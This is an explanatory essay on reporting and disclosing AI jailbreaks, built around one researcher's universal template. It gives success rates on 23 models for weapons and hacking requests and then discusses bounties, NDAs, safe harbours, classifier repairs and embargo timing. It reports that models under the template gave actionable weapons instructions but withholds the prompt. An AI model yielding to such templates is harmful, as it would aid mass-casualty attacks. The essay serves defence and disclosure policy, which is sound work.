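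Every technique in the template was already public, as Barton-Cooper found when he searched the research literature afterwards. Slightly later, a jailbreaker known as Pliny independently posted a different prompt that took a similar approach and worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. FAR.AI's results suggest that people should often arrive independently at different prompts that do the same job.

Barton-Cooper's tool for drawing bad behaviour out of models needed an afternoon's work to produce a jailbreak. He advises researchers who build such tools to ask, before releasing them, how few changes would produce one.

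### How widely it worked

He later tested a refined version on 179 harmful requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The test covered 23 models from seven providers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok. It included no OpenAI models.

Each model received every request twice, once plainly and once inside the template. Where the model allowed it, Barton-Cooper ran the test both with and without the step-by-step reasoning that many models can do before answering. Another AI model graded the answers, and only those with the highest possible score counted as successes. These are some of the success rates inside the template:

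| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

On the nine most vulnerable models, the template worked for 84 to 100% of requests. All but four of the 23 models, three newer Anthropic models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, gave at least one full answer. Muse Spark's filters blocked 114 of the 179 requests with reasoning off and all of them with reasoning on. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, which had no such filters, answered almost every request.

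Reasoning usually made models more resistant, and Kimi K3 often identified the template as a jailbreak in its reasoning. But reasoning did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, which apparently used the extra time to write more detailed harmful answers.

The percentages come from a single run, and the grader misjudged about 1% of the answers it passed. A biologist at SecureBio, which works on biological risks, read a sample of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok. Some of the technical instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the jailbreak tax had not made the answers harmless, because they still contained extensive, actionable detail on subjects with a particularly high risk of misuse.

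### Who answered and what changed

Barton-Cooper began reporting the template in September 2025. He tried to reach every affected company, through official channels where he could find them and informally where he couldn't, and gave the full prompt to the developers he reached. (His public account leaves out the prompt and the details of how its parts fit together.)

He describes his exchange with SpaceXAI in the most detail. The company's bounty programme excludes problems with the model itself and directs them to a safety email address. In October he sent that address screenshots of several dangerous answers, including a redacted excerpt from step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply.

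Even so, Grok 4, which had been among the easiest models to jailbreak between September and November 2025, answered only 11% of the requests in more recent tests. Grok 4.5 gave one partial answer. Grok 4 was already on sale when he first tested it, so SpaceXAI appears to have added safeguards to an existing model, though nobody has confirmed that the report was the reason.

Some developers fixed the problem, while others kept releasing vulnerable models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 resisted much better than K2.5, and Anthropic's newer models resisted completely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered between a quarter and a third of the requests, including most of those about hacking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered nearly all of them. Newer models tend to have better safeguards anyway, so these comparisons can't show which companies acted on the report.

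A model that resists the reported prompt may still be easy to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave Barton-Cooper one partial answer in hundreds of attempts, yet most of the prompts that FAR.AI's experienced tester chose got past its safeguards. If SpaceXAI did act on Barton-Cooper's report, it blocked his prompt and perhaps similar ones, but many others still worked. A finder who wants to know whether a company has fixed the underlying weakness should therefore retest with several variations as well as the original prompt.

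### Where a finder can report

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The two companies' biology programmes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the finder promises to keep certain information secret. The table gives the terms for the first eight months of 2026.

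| Channel | Scope | Who may submit | Secrecy terms | Payment | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Accepted applicants | NDA | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix | Apparently only with consent |
| Anthropic, biology form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Anyone | None stated | None stated | Not stated | Not stated |
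| Anthropic, hacking programme | Hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No NDA | None | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats, on GPT-5.6 and later models | Accepted applicants | NDA | $50,000, or less for partial success | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Google | Jailbreaks excluded; feedback tools inside the product | Any user | None stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
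| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded | No dedicated route | None stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks excluded from the bounty; safety email address | Anyone | None stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |

The two biology bounties work in similar ways. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, run through the reporting platform HackerOne, gives participants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current safeguards. Anthropic judges the answers by an internal rubric and pays more for those that are more detailed and accurate.

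OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes a challenge to find one prompt that gets the model to answer five biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) turned this temporary contest into an ongoing programme and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own terms mention only biology. A prompt that draws out instructions for a chemical weapon, such as the one Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI, would not clearly qualify for either.

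They also exaggerate slightly when they write that a finder outside the bounties has no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a form for universal biology jailbreaks, apparently open to anyone. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from rewards in its general bug-bounty rules of May 2026, but gives an email address for them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Both routes let an outsider send the prompt without signing anything. Neither includes a promise to fix the jailbreak or a date after which the finder may publish.

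Anthropic's hacking programme, announced in early July, is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Its main weakness is its narrow scope, since anyone who finds a hacking jailbreak for another Claude model has to report it to the general email address.

OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for attacks that hijack its agents or expose private data. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks when it launched the program in March, giving as examples prompts that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. According to Quinn, payments go up to $7,500.

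### What a report is worth

OpenAI pays more for the worst flaws in its ordinary software than the $50,000 it offers for a universal biology jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, that an exceptional critical flaw can earn $100,000 before bonuses. A more routine critical flaw in a core product earns up to $30,000, so the jailbreak reward is more than a token sum, but the finder has to get into the private programme first.

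Contests also pay for jailbreaks. According to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan relaunched its attack competition in October with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. The contest rewards people who search for jailbreaks, but someone who has already found one still needs a way to report it to the developer.

A person could find a prompt that jailbreaks many widely used models and have nowhere to claim a reward, as Barton-Cooper's template shows. The template worked best on older models and on those from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Google. Anthropic was the only company in his test with a jailbreak bounty, and its newest models resisted the template.

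Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. The concern is reasonable but applies mainly to companies that pay nothing.

### Why most companies leave jailbreaks out

The leading developers are unusual in having any policy on jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors receive reports of security flaws. The sample ranged from makers of large models to sellers of AI apps and data-science platforms. The study appeared at USENIX Security in 2026 but covers policies only up to August 2025, so it does not include the newer programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

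The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors, or 36%. Another 40% paid for reports, and the rest accepted them without payment or gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Of the eleven vendors that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them and eight excluded them.

The study gives the acceptance rate for jailbreaks as 27%, but this is three of the eleven that mentioned them. Only about 1% of the whole sample explicitly invited such reports. Some of the others may accept them under general rules or in private programmes, but a finder cannot know that in advance.

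Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that threatened their customers or their own property. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned attempts to copy a model accepted reports of those. Google excludes jailbreaks for a related reason, that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. It also says that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

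The first reason makes sense for ordinary software, where people who trick a program into misbehaving on their own screens usually harm nobody. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks that help people make weapons, because the victims are not users of the product. A bounty designed only to protect customers will therefore miss the most dangerous jailbreaks.

The second reason isn't conclusive either. A company can block a particular jailbreak even if it will never block them all, and several of the newer models in Barton-Cooper's test resisted his jailbreak. Meta's objection that some of these problems cannot be reproduced consistently doesn't apply to a template that worked on more than 90% of requests to several models.

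A better argument for excluding jailbreaks is the work of reviewing the reports. A public offer to pay for every jailbreak would attract huge numbers of reports of prompts that produce only rude jokes or facts found in encyclopedias. But a company can limit the offer to universal jailbreaks in a dangerous field, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

Google instead relies on feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content and a legal complaint form with a warning that Google may take no action. They received no acknowledgement after using the button. Neither tool had a place to explain a method that works across many questions, so a report of a universal jailbreak would look like a complaint about one bad answer.

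They also suspect that some companies ignore reports because of legal liability. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a developer who records a known risk gives future plaintiffs evidence of negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later withdrew some of that support. This shows companies worry about lawsuits, but not that this worry is why any particular company ignored a report. SpaceXAI could just as easily have sent its automated reply because it had too few staff to handle reports.

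Many small companies build their products on another company's model. Someone who jailbreaks an airline's chatbot, for example, may not know whose model it uses or who can fix it. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies forward reports to the model's developer, or at least name the developer and link to its reporting policy.

### What the secrecy agreements cover

Developers have good reasons to want a binding promise. Anyone can use a working prompt immediately, and an independent finder who leaks one has less to lose than a Linux distribution, which could be removed from a private mailing list for a leak. Participants also learn information that would help an attacker even without a jailbreak, such as Anthropic's test questions and details of its classifiers.

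Some details may also need to stay secret after a developer blocks a prompt, since the method behind it can still work in other prompts. This is the best defence of Anthropic's rule that participants need consent to disclose even jailbreaks that have been fixed.

The agreements still go well beyond that need. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 version of the bounty covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A finder would apparently need permission to tell the public that the company had taken five months to reply, even though knowing this wouldn't help attackers once the flaw was fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

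Anthropic's terms are also lopsided. The company may indefinitely use, share and publish the data that participants submit, while participants need its consent to discuss their own discoveries.

The restriction on telling other developers is the hardest to justify on security grounds. If a prompt works on three companies' models and the finder may tell only one, attackers can keep using it on the other two. The restriction also conflicts with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Anthropic asks in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services report it separately to each organisation, and it promises in its bug-bounty rules never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services.

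Secrecy terms may also deter finders from reporting. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its faults, especially when it may not pay. Users of the technology forum Hacker News mostly criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty for similar reasons. One wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These complaints don't show how many capable people stayed away. But some jailbreakers do post their prompts publicly instead of reporting them, and one public post can do more damage than many carefully worded research papers.

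Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the agreements but add exceptions that let finders notify governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's hacking programme suggests that a company can accept reports on even looser terms. Anthropic could reply that a leaked biological prompt might contribute to deaths on a scale that a hacking prompt probably would not. That risk would justify a longer embargo for biological prompts and answers, but not permanent control over what finders may reveal about a company's response.

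Until the terms change, a finder whose prompt works on several companies' models should ask the first company, before signing, for written permission to notify the others. After signing, the finder can notify them only if the first company chooses to allow it.

### Legal risk and safe harbours

A finder can get into trouble even without signing anything. They have to request weapons instructions to show that a jailbreak produces them, and the developers' usage policies forbid such requests. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who research and report flaws in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI, but only 18% of the others.

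These promises often depend on the finder staying within the programme's scope. Anthropic promises in its general bug-bounty rules not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it decides who qualifies. In the same rules, it puts jailbreaks out of scope but invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who does.

Anthropic also tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. One demonstration is often enough for a software flaw, but a tester has to try many harmful requests to find out whether a jailbreak is universal. Barton-Cooper's full evaluation sent about 7,500 through the template. Someone who finds a jailbreak can reduce the risk by running a small test first and asking the developer to authorise or carry out the rest.

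According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also predates most research on jailbreaks, which can be done without breaking into a system.

In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies can choose to adopt. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

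The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A person testing one prompt on models from seven companies would need all seven to adopt it or make a similar promise. This gives finders a reason to test fewer models, so they may never learn which other developers to warn.

### Reporting through a third party

A coordinator can spare the finder some of these negotiations. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a note on jailbreaks found by David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle. According to the note, the first affected eight AI services and the second affected seven. Almost exactly the same wording worked on all of them.

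CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, which then offered Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days and X only 17.

DeepSeek was the only company with a statement on record. It described the first finding as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" in one place and affected in another. It lists the other six companies as "unknown", although according to its summary, various vendors had supplied statements and changed their services. Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected products, but the note has no entry for Microsoft.

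CERT/CC had therefore reached seven companies for the finders and set a publication date that none of them controlled. It could not make the companies answer, and readers of the note still can't tell which companies fixed which jailbreaks. The companies may also have felt little urgency, because CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own.

A newer tool called FLARE-AI sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released it in July 2026. It makes reporting easier for the finder, but still depends on the companies being willing to respond.

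Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic proposed in its early *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers share significant risks and the measures they take against them. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A finder who reports to one member might therefore reach the others indirectly. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, and until it does, a finder can't safely assume that a report to one member has reached the others. Companies outside the Forum would still need a separate warning.

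CNAS proposes making the US government the clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. Officials could put more pressure on a slow company than CERT/CC can, but they could also respond more drastically than the finder intended, a risk that the export controls on Fable 5 made clear.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent organisation that accepts reports all year, checks who the submitters are and grades each jailbreak against a shared standard. It would warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help submitters publish and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

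This would have suited Barton-Cooper's case. He could have sent the template once, and SpaceXAI would have found an organisation that publishes repair times harder to ignore than a stranger's email. The published times might be more useful than the bounty, because they would also put pressure on companies that don't contribute to the fund.

The clearinghouse would hold working prompts for many companies' models, including some that nobody had repaired, which would make it an obvious target for theft. Warning developers simultaneously would also give each prompt to many people, and Microsoft's early-warning programme shows that a single careless or dishonest recipient is enough to cause a leak. The clearinghouse could reduce this danger by first sending each developer only the results for its own models, then releasing the full prompt once the developer had named a small team to receive it.

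## Deciding how long to keep the prompt secret

An embargo on a prompt is useful if developers can fix their models before attackers find the prompt or a substitute. To choose the length of the embargo, the finder has to estimate how long a fix will take and how soon somebody else is likely to find a prompt that works.

### What counts as a fix

To stop a jailbreak, a language model's developer has to change how the whole system responds. A software vendor fixes a flaw by correcting the faulty lines of code, but no single line makes a jailbreak work.

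The developer can retrain the model until it refuses. This is expensive, as Ming, Chen and colleagues explain in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), because the tendency to refuse is spread through the model's parameters. The developer can also add or update a classifier without changing the model, or restrict users instead of prompts. OpenAI, for example, makes its models refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers risky.

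Some elicitation prompts don't break any safeguard, so the developer has nothing to repair and must instead decide whether to forbid a use it had allowed.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives rough times for these repairs. Adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence that takes weeks to months. The company's speed also depends on how good the jailbreak is, what the fix would cost, how much it would inconvenience legitimate users, and whether the jailbreak is already widely known. Giving priority to widely known jailbreaks is sensible for Anthropic, but it means that someone who reports a jailbreak confidentially may have to wait while the company fixes a public one.

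### The Claude Fable 5 repair

Anthropic announced a fix 18 days after the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline. The new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

That qualification matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting a useful answer, 50 attempts would give an attacker about a 40% chance of getting at least one. A company that watches for repeated blocked requests might close the account before the attacker succeeds.

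Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra protection interferes with legitimate work. The company has promised to reduce these false alarms, and each adjustment could make the original technique work again. A finder should therefore retest a fix some weeks after it appears.

Eighteen days is a poor guide to how long an ordinary report would take. Anthropic had extra reason to hurry because it needed to get a government order lifted and nobody could use its flagship product. The model was also offline during the repair, so nobody could use the technique on it, whereas in an ordinary embargo the vulnerable model stays on sale.

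### Learning from one example

In 2024, people were breaking new defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers stop looking for a perfect defence and get better at blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appears.

The researchers tested the idea with six known families of attack on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A classifier screened the requests sent to each model. The researchers gave the defence a few successful prompts from each family, and in some tests only one. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations for each family, aimed at different harmful requests, which the researchers used to update the defence. They then attacked again with new prompts from the same families and with modified versions that had not been used in the update.

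Of the five kinds of update tested, retraining the classifier worked best. With one example from each family, it reduced the success rate of the original attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of modified attacks by a factor of more than 15. About 12% of all attacks got through the retrained classifier when it was trained without the imitations, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set. Simple text filters also did well against the original families, but much worse against the modified versions.

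The retrained classifier refused harmless requests only slightly more often than before. However, the researchers took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the classifier could refuse real users' harmless requests more often than the test showed, as happened with Fable 5.

The experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. It also shows why the developer needs the actual prompt, since a vague description would give the system nothing to imitate. But the researchers wrote the modified attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the new defence and design an attack to beat it. They left that possibility for later work.

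How well rapid response works also depends on the kind of harm. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious damage, because the fix would come after the first successful attack. It works better where an attacker needs help over a long period. In its 2025 report, Anthropic assumed that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and admitted that its protection was weaker against threats that need less guidance.

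### What followed the experiment

Companies now do much of this routinely. OpenAI has a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock, and it reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check that earlier fixes still hold.

The Chinese security company Sangfor has automated most of the process. Its system writes training examples for a new threat, checks them, retrains a small classifier and tests the result. Ming and colleagues report that this takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas staff working by hand needed 40 to 90 hours. To pass, an updated classifier must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier one. (The score counts both missed attacks and harmless requests blocked by mistake.)

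Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats, which included jailbreaks and kinds of harmful content the classifier had not learned to recognise. It failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language that the models writing its training examples handle poorly, and staff took over. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so these results are weak evidence about jailbreaks that work through long conversations.

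The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat. Sangfor's staff start each update with at least 30 examples, so a finder who reports several variations along with the original prompt may save the developer some work.

### Blocking the wording but not the method

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and repair with AISI. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and some kept working throughout long tasks. OpenAI blocked each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. AISI's testers could see the safeguards' internal reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, which an attacker could not, so an attacker would probably have needed longer to find the jailbreaks.

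OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After further repairs, the model completed none. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. An attacker who found a version that the repairs missed would get nearly all of that ability.

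Fixed defences do badly against attackers who adapt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed defences against software that revises its attacks as it goes. One such attack succeeded 50% of the time on an unprotected system, and 39.9% and 35.2% of the time against the two defences.

A retest with variations of the prompt is more informative if the finder has withheld a few of them from the developer. If the withheld variations still work, ending the embargo would give attackers a description of a working method.

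### Other developers and downloaded models

A classifier built for one model may be useless on another. Some of the classifiers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 look for patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. Those patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, even within a product family. Another company would have to train new ones for its own model.

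Examples of a jailbreak are easier to share than a finished defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest their proposed clearinghouse could securely host collections of these examples, which developers would use to train their own classifiers.

Attackers can't study a hosted model's fix for clues to the flaw, as they do with a software patch, because they can't download the classifier. They see only that certain requests have stopped working. A company that quietly fixes a jailbreak early therefore puts other companies in less danger than a Linux distribution does when it ships a patch early. The danger rises if the company also announces what it fixed.

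Nobody can repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The developer can train a more resistant successor, and companies that host the model can put a classifier in front of it, but a person who runs a private copy can keep using the old version without one. An embargo gives hosting companies time to prepare, but it won't make private copies safe, however long it lasts.

### The chance that someone else has found it

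Suppose other people find the prompt, or a substitute, at an average rate of *r* times a year. If the rate is constant and they work independently, the chance that at least one person has found it after *t* years is:

P = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula comes from dividing the time into many short intervals. In each interval, the chance that nobody finds the prompt is slightly below 1. Multiplying these chances together gives e^(−*rt*), the chance that nobody finds it in the whole period. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody does.

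| Rate of rediscovery | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (*r* = 0.057) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| 20% a year (*r* = 0.2) | 0.4% | 1.6% | About 5% | 18% |
| Four finds a year (*r* = 4) | 7% | 28% | 63% | 98% |

For 90 days, *t* is 90/365. At four finds a year, *rt* is about 0.99, so the chance of rediscovery is about 63%.

The two lower rates come from studies of software flaws. The rate of four a year is an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual rate for prompts. Ten teams would be enough to produce four a year if each succeeded once every two and a half years. The actual rate could be far higher for a weakly protected model, where FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58. It could be much lower for a model that expert teams have failed to break in weeks of trying.

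The assumed rediscovery rate therefore matters much more than whether the embargo lasts 60 or 90 days. With a 90-day embargo, the repair will very likely be finished before anyone else finds the prompt if either of the two software rates applies, but probably not if the rate is four finds a year.

### Where the formula can mislead

People who search for jailbreaks read the same papers, try the same public techniques and often start work on the same day, when a new model comes out. As a result, their discoveries tend to come close together, as the three reports of the PHP flaw did in August 2026.

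The finder is also unsure of the rate of rediscovery. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 7.8 a year, an average of four. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 5% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one, so the overall chance is about 45%. Putting the average rate into the formula gives 63%, which exaggerates the risk. The two rates also call for different embargoes, so the overall chance is not enough to set the deadline. Looking for a substitute first would help the finder tell which rate applies.

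The rate of rediscovery won't stay constant. Search tools improve, contests offer prizes, and somebody may publish a related technique. If the rate is one rediscovery a year for the first 60 days, the chance that someone finds the prompt by then is 15%. If a public post then raises the rate to 12 a year, the chance reaches 68% by day 90. Most of the risk comes from the last month, so a finder who set the deadline at the start and never reviewed it would miss the increase.

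Someone else may also have found the prompt first. If the model had already been on sale for 60 days when the embargo began, a rate of four discoveries a year implies a 48% chance that another person already had a working prompt. By the end of a 90-day embargo, the chance would be 81%.

Most people who find a jailbreak are not planning an attack. If four people a year find the prompt, and one in ten finders is hostile while the rest keep quiet or report it privately, there are on average 0.4 hostile finds a year, and the chance of one within 90 days is about 9%. But a hostile finder may share the prompt, and a friendly one may post it to get attention.

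The formula also accounts only for whether anyone has the prompt, not for how many people do. Even if one criminal group finds it during the embargo, secrecy keeps it from people who could copy a prompt but not write one, so a 63% chance of rediscovery is a strong reason to hurry the repair but a weak reason to publish the prompt.

### When publication helps defenders

What happens when the secrecy ends depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication, which is the comparison Shevlane and Dafoe make.

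Attackers gain little from publication of the prompt if they would have found it themselves or heard about it from each other. They also gain little if they can't use it, and an attack may still require money, equipment and skills that most of them lack.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Publication helps them most if it brings in more people to work on the problem and if an effective solution exists that can reach everyone at a reasonable cost. In the extreme case of nuclear weapons, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

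Disclosing software flaws usually does well on this test, partly because attackers find new flaws so constantly that publishing one more often helps them little. Shevlane and Dafoe expected disclosing AI research to do worse more often. They cite a case in which criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Automatic detection offers limited protection because attackers can keep whatever gets past the detector. Researchers who filtered AI-written news articles through a detector found the remaining articles harder to catch, unless they retrained the detector on many new examples.

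This is why they objected to copying the disclosure timetable used for software. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt GPT-2, had criticised OpenAI for holding the model back for several months, when software researchers often wait only about one. Waiting a month makes sense if a patch will be ready by then, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a problem that has no patch.

Jailbreaks don't fit neatly on either side:

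| | Software flaw | Faked voices | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Depends on their skills and on what researchers publish | Varies from minutes to weeks of expert work | Usually easily, if the model has weak safeguards |
| Is there a fix? | Usually a complete one | Only partial ones | Often within days for the wording, less surely for the method | Not for existing copies |
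| Can the fix reach everyone? | Mostly, through updates | Only if people change their habits | At once for one company's users, but separately for each company | No |

Faster repairs make hosted models look more like software than Shevlane and Dafoe's examples did. Outside finders also tell defenders something new, although Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that large technology companies may be the most likely to discover a problem themselves. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a powerful AI chip to look for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and AISI still found some that OpenAI had missed.

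But OpenAI got that benefit from a private report. Publishing the prompt would have helped attackers a great deal without helping the company any further. This favours reporting privately first to the few large companies that can repair their own models. Publication does more for defenders the finder can't identify or reach, such as small firms that have built products on a vulnerable model.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only security. Publication has other benefits, such as letting the public hold a slow company to account, and these are a reason to end an embargo even when publishing the prompt would no longer help anyone repair a model.

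### Setting the deadline

No disclosure deadline for jailbreaks is as well established as Project Zero's 90 days for software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for a limited embargo that allows reasonable time for a fix, but don't specify its length. Anthropic aims to share details of serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days, and of lesser ones after 45, taking the release of a patch into account.

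For a jailbreak of a hosted model, 30 days is a reasonable starting point. That is three times the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for adjusting a classifier, so it leaves time for testing and a second attempt. If other people rediscover the prompt at a rate of four times a year, the chance that somebody else finds it is 28% after 30 days, less than half the chance after 90 days.

A finder can also start from the risk and work back to a date. If *p* is the highest chance of rediscovery the finder will accept, the longest embargo is:

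*t* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *r*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10% risk, the formula gives about 10 days at four finds a year and more than six months at 20% a year. If this period is shorter than the time the developer needs, the finder shouldn't publish when it ends, because everyone could then use the prompt while it still works. The developer needs temporary protection by then, such as stricter blocking or limits on who can use the model, even if this inconveniences customers.

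The finder should state the date when secrecy will end in the first message and give every affected company the prompt at about the same time. When CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks in 2025, X had only about a third as long to respond as the companies notified first. The finder should also ask each company for a progress report after about ten days, because by then a classifier fix should be either ready or clearly insufficient.

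A company's announcement of a fix is not enough to end the embargo. A configuration problem kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A finder who schedules the retest a week before the deadline has time to resolve such a problem.

### When to shorten it

The clearest reason to shorten an embargo is that attackers are already using the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks in attacks. Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days when attackers are exploiting a software flaw, and a similar limit makes sense for a prompt that a classifier can block.

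The developer is in the best position to notice whether other people are using the prompt. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for jailbreaks, and pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets. An independent finder usually can't do this, and should ask the developer to search its records for the prompt and to agree to report any sign of use. Finding no sign of use is only weak evidence that nobody is using it. In the 2012 study of software flaws, attackers had used flaws for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them.

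The embargo should also end early if someone posts the prompt or another that works as well, since secrecy then mostly keeps defenders uninformed. It should also end early if a company refuses to fix the problem, although the other companies may still need their remaining time. In either case, the finder can warn users and other developers earlier than planned without releasing the prompt.

Governments can also cut the time short, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. A finder who tells officials about a prompt may lose control of the timetable.

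### When to extend it

A developer that asks for more time should show why it needs it. Good evidence would be a failed retest followed by a new approach, or a partial fix with a date for the rest. A short extension also makes sense when one company has finished its fix and another is days away. Two weeks, the most that Project Zero allows, is usually enough in that case.

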